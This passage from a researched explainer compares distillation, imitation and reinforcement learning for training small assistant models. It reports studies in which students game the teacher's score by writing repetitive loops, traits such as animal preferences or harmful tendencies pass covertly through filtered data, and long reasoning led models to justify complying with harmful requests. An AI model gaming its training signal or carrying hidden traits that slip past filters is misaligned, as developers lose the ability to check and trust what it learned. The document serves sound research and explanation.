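| 1.7B student, after | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The training loss settled smoothly and accuracy rose in both cases, so a developer watching only those two numbers could have missed the collapse.

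The cause was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained students' answers by the average score the teacher gave their tokens. The best-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct in the successful pair, but long, repetitive and almost never correct in the other. These long, repetitive answers were rare at first, but training made them the norm.

A loop can score so well because, once a phrase has repeated several times, both models give the next repetition a probability close to 1, so its tokens score close to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student gets −5 for entering the loop and nothing for the rest of its 8,000 tokens. A serious attempt of 1,000 tokens, on which the two models disagree slightly throughout, averages −0.05 per token, for a total of −50. The loop has a better average and a better total. A student too weak to match the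 teacher's reasoning can therefore reduce its divergence by writing predictable text. Ross and Bagnell's student driver, who learned to go over the cliff, had the same problem.

Thinking Machines' claim therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The teacher gives the repeated words a high probability, but only because of the text before them, and it would rarely have written them itself. A phone assistant could similarly open the same event again and again if the teacher came to rate another repetition as the most likely next step.

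Two remedies worked. The first was to exclude from training any answers that reached the length limit, which raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of its answers remained for training. The gain was similar with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only half a percentage point with an 8-billion-parameter one. The second was to train the student on demonstrations first, after which it never collapsed and reached 16.4%. Some of that lead came from the student being better at the start. For a phone agent, the equivalent of the length limit would be the maximum number of steps.

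### More reliable, but no new problems solved

Even when distillation worked, Cui and colleagues found no sign that the student could solve anything it couldn't solve before. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter student 256 tries at each AIME problem, before and after training with each of two teachers. The trained student did far better than the untrained one on a single try, but no better when given all 256.

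A few problems still seemed unsolvable for the student before training. The researchers gave the untrained student another 768 tries at each one and checked the solutions by hand. In every case, either the untrained student had also found a valid solution or the trained student's solution was invalid.

Reliability did improve. With the teacher in the table, the success rate rose on 91% of the problems that the untrained student could already solve, by an average of 22.6 points. That is valuable on a phone, where the user sees one attempt rather than the best of 256. These results come only from small models and mathematics, and allowing more tries might change them. Even so, they add to the case for starting with demonstrations.

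### Why a stronger teacher can fail

The teacher with the highest scores can be a poor choice. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, April 2026) compared two teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was the same size as the student and was made by applying reinforcement learning to it. Training closed more than 80% of the gap between the student and this teacher. The other, a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own series, scored slightly higher than the first teacher but produced no improvement.

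Li and colleagues propose that distillation works only when the two models reason in similar ways and the teacher knows something new to the student. The 7-billion-parameter model came from the same training process as the student. Its better scores may have reflected a closer fit to the same material, in which case it had little new to teach.

A reversed experiment supports this. The researchers used the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student and its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they repeated the training with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which scored slightly higher than this student, the student fell to about the same level as in the first run. On-policy distillation evidently passed on the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not it was an improvement.

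How closely a teacher's predictions resemble the student's matters separately from whether the teacher has new knowledge to offer. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model (one trained only to continue text) was trained with each of two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. It learned more from the teacher that had gone directly from base model to reinforcement learning, whose most probable tokens more often matched its own. The two teachers' overlap with the student later became about equal, but the difference in accuracy remained.

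The 7-billion-parameter teacher failed even though its scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as those of the teacher that succeeded. Given one correct and one incorrect answer by the student, it gives the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that its scores for individual tokens push the student's weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

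A large teacher may also reason in steps that are too big for a small student. If the teacher compares twelve calendars in one sentence, a student that copies it may learn to state a conclusion it can't reliably work out.

The teacher's guidance also gets worse as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off long answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. Compared with letting the student continue alone, this raised accuracy by 37 points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. It became unstable with limits of 10,000 and 15,000, and at the longest limit the instability began at the ends of answers and spread toward their beginnings. The meeting task takes only several hundred tokens, so this matters more for assistants that reason at length or work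 through many screens.

Developers can reduce a mismatch between teacher and student before distillation starts. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 of its teacher's answers gave it a lasting advantage over a student that went straight to distillation. Using problems from the teacher's training also helped, as did wording problems the way they were worded in that training. But reusing the teacher's problems made the student's output much less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in others.

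### When wrong answers score better

Since the teacher's scores act as a reward, they ought to favor correct answers. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how often they don't. Students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters answered each question 16 times, and teachers with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored the answers. The table gives the share of questions on which a wrong answer had a lower reverse KL than a correct one, which means that distillation would favor it:

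| Type of question | Range across the model pairs |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.7–39.0% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 31.9–39.2% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 27.5–50.4% |
| Specialist knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 37.5–65.6% |

Larger teachers were not much better. Increasing the teacher's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered the share on the easier mathematics set from 36.3% to 34.7%, but raised it on SuperGPQA from 59.7% to 65.6%.

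Zhan and colleagues read this as the teacher preferring wrong answers, which is slightly too strong. The measure also depends on the student's own probabilities and adds up over all the tokens, so a wrong answer can score better partly because it is short. Even so, a developer who trains on the measure can end up reinforcing wrong answers. Adding a reward for correct results to the teacher's scores, as Xiaomi did, can offset such mistakes.

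Another option is to change the teacher. Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bring teachers closer to a small model's predictions while preserving their ability at the task. Students of these teachers did better than students trained with the usual methods. When the researchers reversed one term in the objective, the teachers still performed well but their students collapsed. Zhan and colleagues suggest using this to protect models from unauthorized copying. A developer who distills another company's model might therefore find that the company has deliberately made it a poor guide.

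### Two good teachers can conflict

A meeting assistant has to choose between using the calendar and answering directly. A developer might train a specialist model for each and distill both into one student. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Routing sends each of the student's attempts to one suitable teacher, while aggregation combines several teachers' scores for the same attempt. Routing avoids conflicting scores for the same attempt, but training on the different teachers' scores still changes the same student weights.

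Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tested routing in July 2026 with a 9-billion-parameter student and two teachers made from the same model. These are the percentages of cases in which the student called a tool:

| Training | When it should have answered directly | When it needed a tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 68.5 |
| Copying a mixture of examples | 4.9 | 75.5 |
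| Two teachers | 13.7 | 91.4 |
| Two teachers, with Soft Clamp | 9.0 | 87.5 |

Training with the two teachers made the student much better at using tools when it needed them, but that student also used them unnecessarily almost three times as often as the student that copied examples. In longer conversations, it made at least three tool calls in a row on 14.8% of turns, compared with 5.1% for the other student. Such an assistant might search the calendar again when the user only says thanks. That would waste time and battery, and an unnecessary edit would be worse.

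The tool teacher dominated even though its examples contained fewer tokens and the student disagreed with it less on average. Shen and colleagues attribute this to some tokens mattering far more than others. A tool call opens with a special marker, and once the student has written it, the rest of the message has to be a tool call, whereas lessons about direct answers are spread over many ordinary words. Soft Clamp limits the influence of any token with an unusually large disagreement, which reduced the unnecessary calls but also prevented some necessary ones.

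A later version of the paper identifies a more specific cause. To save computation, the training compared only the 32 tokens that the teacher ranked most probable at each point. The tool teacher ranked the marker first, so training raised its probability. The direct-answer teacher ranked it outside the top 32, so training never directly lowered its probability. Putting the marker back into the comparison reduced unnecessary calls from 14.2% to 3.7%, whereas adding a different improbable token reduced them only to 13.3%. This is strong evidence that the omission was part of the cause. However, putting the marker back also reduced the share of necessary calls that the student made from 91.5% to 79.1%.

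Including the student's own 32 most probable tokens was a better compromise, with 7.4% unnecessary calls and 87.0% of the necessary ones. It added about 16% to the training time per step. The best setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For an assistant that can send messages to colleagues, an unnecessary action may well do more harm than a missed one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

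Teachers can also pass on things that nobody meant to teach. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they named subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the method and repeated part of it:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves owls.
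2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything else.
4. A student that starts from the same model trains on the numbers, without the instruction.

The student then names owls as its favorite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait passed on was a harmful tendency instead of a favorite animal.

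The repeat study confirmed the effect but found that it varied widely. It was clear in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student whose teacher had instructions to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. For a few animals, such as elephants and dogs, the student became less likely to name the teacher's favorite. Replacing the numbers with chess moves usually weakened the effect.

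### Why a shared starting point matters

A simplified calculation shows how numbers can carry a love of owls. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its trait. On any text x, the teacher's outputs then shift by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared difference from the teacher, then:

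student's change in weights = η · J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

(student's change) · Δ = η · ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The second line measures how far the student moves in the direction of the teacher's change. It can't be negative, whatever the text is about, so matching the teacher on numbers tends to bring the student closer to the teacher in general. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

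*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the instruction to love owls acts like a shift of the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. The direction is partly specific to each model, so the shift has less effect on other models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They trained many small students on numbers and counted the runs in which the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

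| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these shares are well above chance. Transfer therefore does not require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but it is usually slight when they do not. A 3-billion-parameter phone model that learns from a much larger model would normally be among the weaker cases. The risk is greater when the teacher is a modified copy of the student, like the specialists that Yang and colleagues made with reinforcement learning.

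The preference still passed to the student when Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on the student's own continuations of ordinary documents, and it took fewer training steps than with numbers. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000.

Teachers can also pass skills to students this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student from the same base model got better at counting letters after copying those answers. A control student's accuracy stayed at the original 26.6%.

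### Do small adapters make it worse?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of training with adapters. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One student named wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50% of answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 13% without it.

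*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this in November. Smaller adapters need a higher learning rate (larger training steps), and once the rate was tuned for each size, the smallest adapters showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that trained all its weights. These figures are close to worst cases because the paper reports results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for each size.

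Training all the weights instead of an adapter can also transfer a preference. Feng and colleagues found that this takes far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed such transfer in a small model. Penalties that keep a student close to its starting weights also strengthened the effect. This is a problem for developers, who use small adapters and such penalties to limit unwanted changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that these limits favor simple solutions, and that "love cats" is a simpler way to account for the teacher's numbers than a long list of small adjustments.

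### What filtering can and can't do

Filters can remove what someone can recognize, such as a failed attempt, a cheat or an open mention of a trait. They work much less well when no single example looks wrong. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5, so filtering with such a classifier would have been little better than removing examples at random.

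Ordinary text contains more evidence that a filter can use. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A judge model that knew the preference removed every answer it found suspicious, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they came from other model families. Later work found that people and judge models could often identify faint traces of the preference in those answers, so a stricter filter might have stopped some of the transfer.

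Filtering can also act on single tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, an earlier study eliminated the effect by excluding from training the tokens that teacher and student predicted differently. But in useful distillation, the student often has the most to learn from those tokens. Tang and colleagues instead removed animal names from the scoring, which greatly reduced the transfer of a love of bears but didn't end it when teacher and student were the same model.

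Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the risk at its source, but the teacher and student may split text into different tokens, and their ways of reasoning are more likely to clash. A developer who needs a closely related teacher can instead test the finished student against a control that learned from an unmodified version of the teacher. The test should include everyday requests as well as direct questions. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal, but put the teacher's favorite into their stories.

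## When is copying the better choice, when is reward, and what does each cost?

A developer has to choose a method for each skill the assistant needs, and the methods differ in what they require as well as in how they fail. For an attempt at the meeting task with eight steps and about 300 tokens, the four main ones compare as follows:

| | Behavior cloning | DAgger | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
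|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose attempts? | The teacher's | The student's, with the teacher taking some turns | The student's | The student's |
| Feedback per attempt | About 300 tokens to copy | 8 corrected actions | About 300 scores | 1 reward |
| Access to the teacher | Its text, once | Its text, throughout training | Its token probabilities, throughout training | None, unless it acts as judge |
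| Practice apps and checker | Neither, though a checker can remove bad demonstrations | Practice apps | Practice apps | Both |
| Can the student pass the teacher? | Sometimes, if a checker removes the teacher's failures | Not by design | Slightly, with a scaled-up reward | Yes, if it sometimes succeeds by itself |

The last row describes the usual case, but the exceptions can be large. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed an 8-billion-parameter teacher that solved 64.5% of a set of logic puzzles. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student collapsed midway through training and finished below the teacher.

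### The price in computing time

An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already copied its teachers' answers and continued its training in two ways. The scores are percentages, and a GPU hour is one processor running for one hour:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) | GPU hours |
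|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, distillation would cost about $3,600 and reinforcement learning about $36,000. Both models were trained only on mathematics and coding problems, and distillation led by just 2 points on science questions.

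Thinking Machines' student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after copying from a teacher on 400,000 prompts. They estimated that reaching 70% by further copying, instead of by on-policy distillation, would take about 2 million prompts. They did not run that training, so the estimate depends on the continuation of an earlier trend, in which each fivefold increase in data added about 10 points.

On that assumption, distillation needed about 9 times less computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the developer had to generate them. These ratios cover only the rise from 60% to 70%. If the initial 400,000 prompts are included, the total saving works out to about 3.4 times with existing answers and 4.4 times without.

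Generating the student's answers takes most of the time in on-policy distillation, so a larger teacher adds less training time than its size suggests. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and each training step took only 20% longer. Shortening the student's answers can save much more time than that. Song and Zheng describe a method called FOPD, which starts with short answers and lengthens them during training. It cut one run from 148 hours to 53 while keeping accuracy within half a point.

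### Do these savings apply to assistants?

A phone agent has to wait for an app to respond after each action, whereas a mathematics attempt is only text. This wait slows DAgger, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, because all three require the student to act. One way to reduce the waiting is to have the student choose its next action at points in the teacher's recorded attempts. In one search-task comparison covered by Song and Zheng, this did about as well as ordinary on-policy distillation. However, it gives the student no practice in situations that only its own mistakes would create.

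The 2026 results on agent tasks support learning from a teacher first, but they don't establish a cost ratio between copying and reinforcement learning, as Qwen3's did. In the software-repair tests by Li and colleagues, DAgger and on-policy distillation did far better than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning had far fewer training tasks. The phone studies by Xu and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues added reinforcement learning after copying, so they measure how much it adds, not which method costs less. A fair comparison would give each method the same total budget for the teacher, the simulated phones and the training.

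### How much can one attempt teach?

Thinking Machines explain the saving by the amount of information in the feedback. A reward at the end carries a fixed number of bits, however long the attempt is, while token scores carry an amount that grows with its length. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of p, the average information per attempt is at most:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

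A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the student succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. Eight attempts at a 10% success rate therefore provide less than 4 bits in total. A teacher that scores each of 300 tokens in an attempt would provide 30 bits per attempt even if each score carried only a tenth of a bit.

Thinking Machines compared the training speed of distillation and reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score, and distillation matched that score in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, so they estimate that it used 50 to 100 times less computation.

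A student trained on a teacher's scores can also reuse the same problem many times. After 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, the student came close to the teacher's performance on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorize the answer, whereas the teacher's scores keep providing information about how to reason.

Feedback with more bits isn't always more useful. The teacher's scores show what the teacher would write, while a reward from a good check shows whether the meeting moved. If the teacher never notifies people, even thousands of its scores won't teach the student to do so, but a check that covers notification will give a reward of 0 whenever the student leaves it out. The student may also use little of the information in the feedback, as in the experiment where a fixed negative number worked about as well as the teacher's scores.

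### Reinforcement learning pays for search

In the Thinking Machines experiment, reinforcement learning had to find a good strategy for solving the problems, while distillation only had to teach that strategy to another model. Thinking Machines describe reinforcement learning as spending most of its computation on search, in which it tries variations on what the model already does and reinforces those that work. A distilled student learns the final strategy without going through the failed variations.

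The Qwen3 comparison leaves out the teacher's search, among other things. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists two large models as teachers, and both had gone through reinforcement learning. For one of them, 170 steps of reinforcement learning had raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Developers who can use an existing teacher don't have to repeat that search. Those who have to build one can spread the compute over several students, as Alibaba did with six smaller models.

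For a single student, building a teacher first may cost more than training the student directly. Song and Zheng describe a study that trained a specialist for each subject and distilled them into one model. Distillation alone cost less than a fifth as much as reinforcement learning on each subject, but training the specialists and distilling them cost 14% to 19% more.

Distillation may also let the student solve a few problems that reinforcement learning doesn't. Given 64 tries at each AIME problem, the Qwen3 student solved 90.0% of the 2024 set both before and after reinforcement learning, but 93.3% after distillation. On the 2025 set, it solved 83.3% before and after reinforcement learning, and 86.7% after distillation. Each set has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem per set. This is weak evidence against Cui and colleagues' finding that distillation made no new problems solvable.

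### Does copying memorize and reward generalize?

Copying might take fewer resources but teach less that carries over to new tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement learning applied what they had learned to the new versions, while models trained by copying struggled. Similarly, a student trained by copying might learn to move a meeting in one phone calendar app but fail when an update renames the buttons. The models still needed some copying first to make their output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

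Later studies found that much of this difference came from the training data. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to training with a single fixed wording of the instructions. When the training data had varied instructions and written reasoning, copying matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap in models that read images to data, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow it.

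The amount of data has differed too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains on many attempts at each problem, whereas copying often uses one correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Copying compared with it as follows:

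| Examples to copy | Number | General reasoning, compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Worse |
| As many correct answers as reinforcement learning produced | 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many attempts in total, including wrong ones | 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, from a mixture of two models | 138,000 | Better |

The best mixture took 90% of its examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. The result shows that copying can pass on general skills, but in this case reinforcement learning had first found most of the solutions being copied.

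One of the twelve tests also suggests that "generalization" can partly mean giving answers in the right form. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the student that copied one answer per problem from the larger model scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because most of its answers weren't in a form the test could score. The student trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between their averages.

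Copying can also look worse than it is if training stops too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. On coding and science, a 14-billion-parameter model often got worse at first, then recovered and passed its starting level. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 solutions worked better than one pass through 20,000. This is hard to reconcile with Tiapkin and colleagues' finding that reusing fixed answers more than about three times did harm. Developers should therefore choose the number of passes by testing on held-out tasks.

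Ren and colleagues' results are less encouraging for models that run on phones. Their 4-billion-parameter student improved less than the larger ones, and their 1.7-billion-parameter student gained little or got worse on every test, though it still wrote long answers. A 3-billion-parameter assistant falls between these two sizes and may do better copying short actions than long reasoning. The long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after they had written out a justification for doing so.

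Chu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too general. Copying can generalize if the examples are varied and the student is capable enough, but the developer has to supply that variety. Reinforcement learning produces some of it because the student tries different approaches. For the meeting assistant, varied examples would include different wordings, screen layouts and calendar conflicts. The developer should also keep at least one app out of training to test whether the assistant generalizes.

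### A decision procedure

These findings suggest an order in which to try the methods:

1. Test the teacher and the student several times on the same tasks, using a check that training won't use.
2. If the teacher usually succeeds, have the student copy its successful attempts.
3. If the student still fails where the teacher succeeds, let it act and have the teacher correct or score what it does.
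4. If the student has caught up with the teacher and still isn't good enough, or the teacher itself fails, train with a reward. This requires a reliable check and a student that succeeds at least occasionally.
5. If neither ever succeeds, make the task easier or find another teacher.

Three parts of the meeting assistant's work lead to different choices.

The command that changes a calendar event has a fixed format, with fields for the event and its new start and end times. A script can fill in invented names and dates to produce thousands of correct examples, so copying is enough to teach the format. Formats may take very little data to learn. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores, probably by teaching the model the form of an answer. Lin and colleagues' results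 suggest varying the wording of the requests. A reward could also teach the format, but the student would first have to produce it by chance.

Moving the meeting takes eight steps. A strong teacher can probably do this reliably, but the student may open the wrong event and not recover. The developer should start with demonstrations and then correct the student's own attempts, using on-policy distillation if the teacher is open and DAgger if it is closed. DAgger is also worth testing with an open teacher because it led in software repair.

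If a program can check the calendar and outbox, a final stage of reinforcement learning can make the assistant more reliable. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which distillation followed by reward training worked better on logic puzzles than using both at once. In mathematics, the advantage was smaller or absent. They also describe RetireOPD, a method that stops using the teacher once the student matches it closely enough and performs well enough on the task.

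**A task the teacher also fails.** Suppose the user wants a meeting time that suits twelve people in four time zones, and the teacher almost always picks one that someone can't make. The developer should first check whether the teacher ever succeeds. If it succeeds 2% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. The developer can sample the teacher many times and train the student to copy the successful attempts.

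If the teacher never succeeds, the student can practice with a reward, perhaps starting with three invitees so that it succeeds often enough to learn. But a short program is a better teacher for this task, because it can check every half-hour slot against all twelve calendars. The program can provide demonstrations and check the student's answers. The assistant could also call the program as a tool, and would then only need to learn when to call it and how to use the result.

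## How can an assistant be updated after release without losing what it could do?

A released assistant needs more training when apps change, when users want new skills, or when failures are found. Each round of training adjusts weights that older skills also depend on, so an assistant that learns a new calendar app may start ignoring a user's request to keep the message to invitees under 50 words. Researchers call this forgetting.

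### A company assistant that stopped following instructions

Thinking Machines measured forgetting in October 2025 while building an assistant that knew their internal documents. They started with Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, and tested it on questions about the company and on IF-eval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions. The scores are percentages:

| Training | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
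|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation from the original model | 41 | 83 |

The chat examples paired prompts from a public dataset with answers by the original Qwen3-8B. Its answers preserved chat ability better than those of the larger Qwen3-32B. However, no proportion of chat examples kept instruction following at 85%. When only an adapter was trained, the model learned less about the company and still forgot.

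For the last row, the model that had lost some of its instruction-following ability answered the chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B scored every token, as in ordinary on-policy distillation. This restored most of the lost ability. The company knowledge score also rose from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no documents. Better instruction following may have helped the model express what it had already learned.

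An earlier version can serve as the teacher because a teacher only has to be better than the student at the skill in question. The original model still followed instructions well, shared the student's vocabulary and made similar predictions. But it knew much less about the company, and when Li and colleagues distilled from an earlier version, the student lost everything it had gained since. Thinking Machines probably avoided this because it used general chat prompts, which rarely touched on company matters. If it had used questions about the company, the teacher would have trained the student to answer as the student did before it saw the documents.

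After teaching the meeting assistant a new calendar app, a developer could likewise distill from the previous release, using requests that don't involve that app.

### Why a model's own answers can still do harm

When Thinking Machines used supervised training to tune Qwen3-32B on its own answers, the model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though such training ought to leave a model unchanged.

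They suggest that the cause is chance variation between batches. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives "find" a probability of 0.9 and "update" 0.1, and a batch contains ten answers that reach that point. Exactly nine of them will use "find" in only 39% of such batches. A batch with eight pulls the probability of "find" toward 0.8. Once the model has changed, the stored answers no longer come from the current model, so the training has become off-policy.

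On-policy distillation avoids this because of how it weights each token:

supervised training: Σ 1 · ∇ log π_student(y_t | s_t)

on-policy distillation: Σ (log π_teacher − log π_student) · ∇ log π_student(y_t | s_t)

Supervised training raises the probability of every token in the batch. In distillation, every token's weight is zero when the student and teacher are identical, so even an unusual batch doesn't change the student. If the student later drifts, the weights pull it back toward the teacher.

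*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports severe forgetting after supervised training on answers that the model wrote before training began. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the training data could be enough to prevent this forgetting. This takes less computation than generating new answers at every step, as reinforcement learning does.

### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

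*Retaining by Doing* compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models. The models trained with reinforcement learning learned the new tasks at least as well and forgot less.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a model the size of the meeting assistant. They used reinforcement learning and supervised training to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated tests stayed nearly level as the new skill improved, but with supervised training they fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result.

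Their explanation is that on-policy training tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose the assistant announces a new meeting time with one group message in 30% of attempts and with separate messages in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. Keeping only the successes and rescaling gives 75% group messages and 25% separate ones. The KL divergence from this new policy to the old one is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. If the assistant instead learns to copy perfectly a demonstrator that always sends separate messages, it also always succeeds, but it has to abandon the method it used most, and its divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30.

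Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the closest successful policy. They found that KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labeling experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

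Two further experiments suggest that the policy a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm used to train it. In the image task, several labels counted as correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least change to the model, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other experiment, supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images as well as text.

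This gives developers an option that takes less compute. When several demonstrations of a task are equally good, developers can train on the ones to which the current assistant already gives the highest probability.

### Turning a demonstration into a hint

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a developer may have only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use demonstrations on-policy without a second model:

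1. The student sees a request and writes its own answer.
2. A teacher copy of the same model sees the request together with a demonstration, and an instruction to write a response of its own.
3. The teacher gives its token probabilities for the student's answer, and the student trains to match them.

The teacher copy is better only because it is given a worked example. On a test of choosing the right tool call, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. The perfect score is expected because the demonstration contains the right call. More importantly, the teacher copy stayed closer to the original model than a model trained on the demonstrations in the usual way (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

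The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and after each update they move 1% to 5% of the way toward the student's current weights. A fixed teacher gave worse results, and using the student's latest weights as the teacher made training unstable.

The results for tool use, in percent, include the remedy that Thinking Machines had proposed:

| Training | New skill | Average of six earlier skills | Instruction following |
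|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 63.2 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| The same, then distillation from the original model | 63.1 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| Self-distillation | 70.6 | 65.4 | 71.9 |

Self-distillation taught the new skill best and caused almost no loss of earlier abilities on average. Distilling from the original model afterwards recovered most of the average loss but less than half of the loss in instruction following. The company assistant had recovered more fully, perhaps because its mixed training data had already limited the loss.

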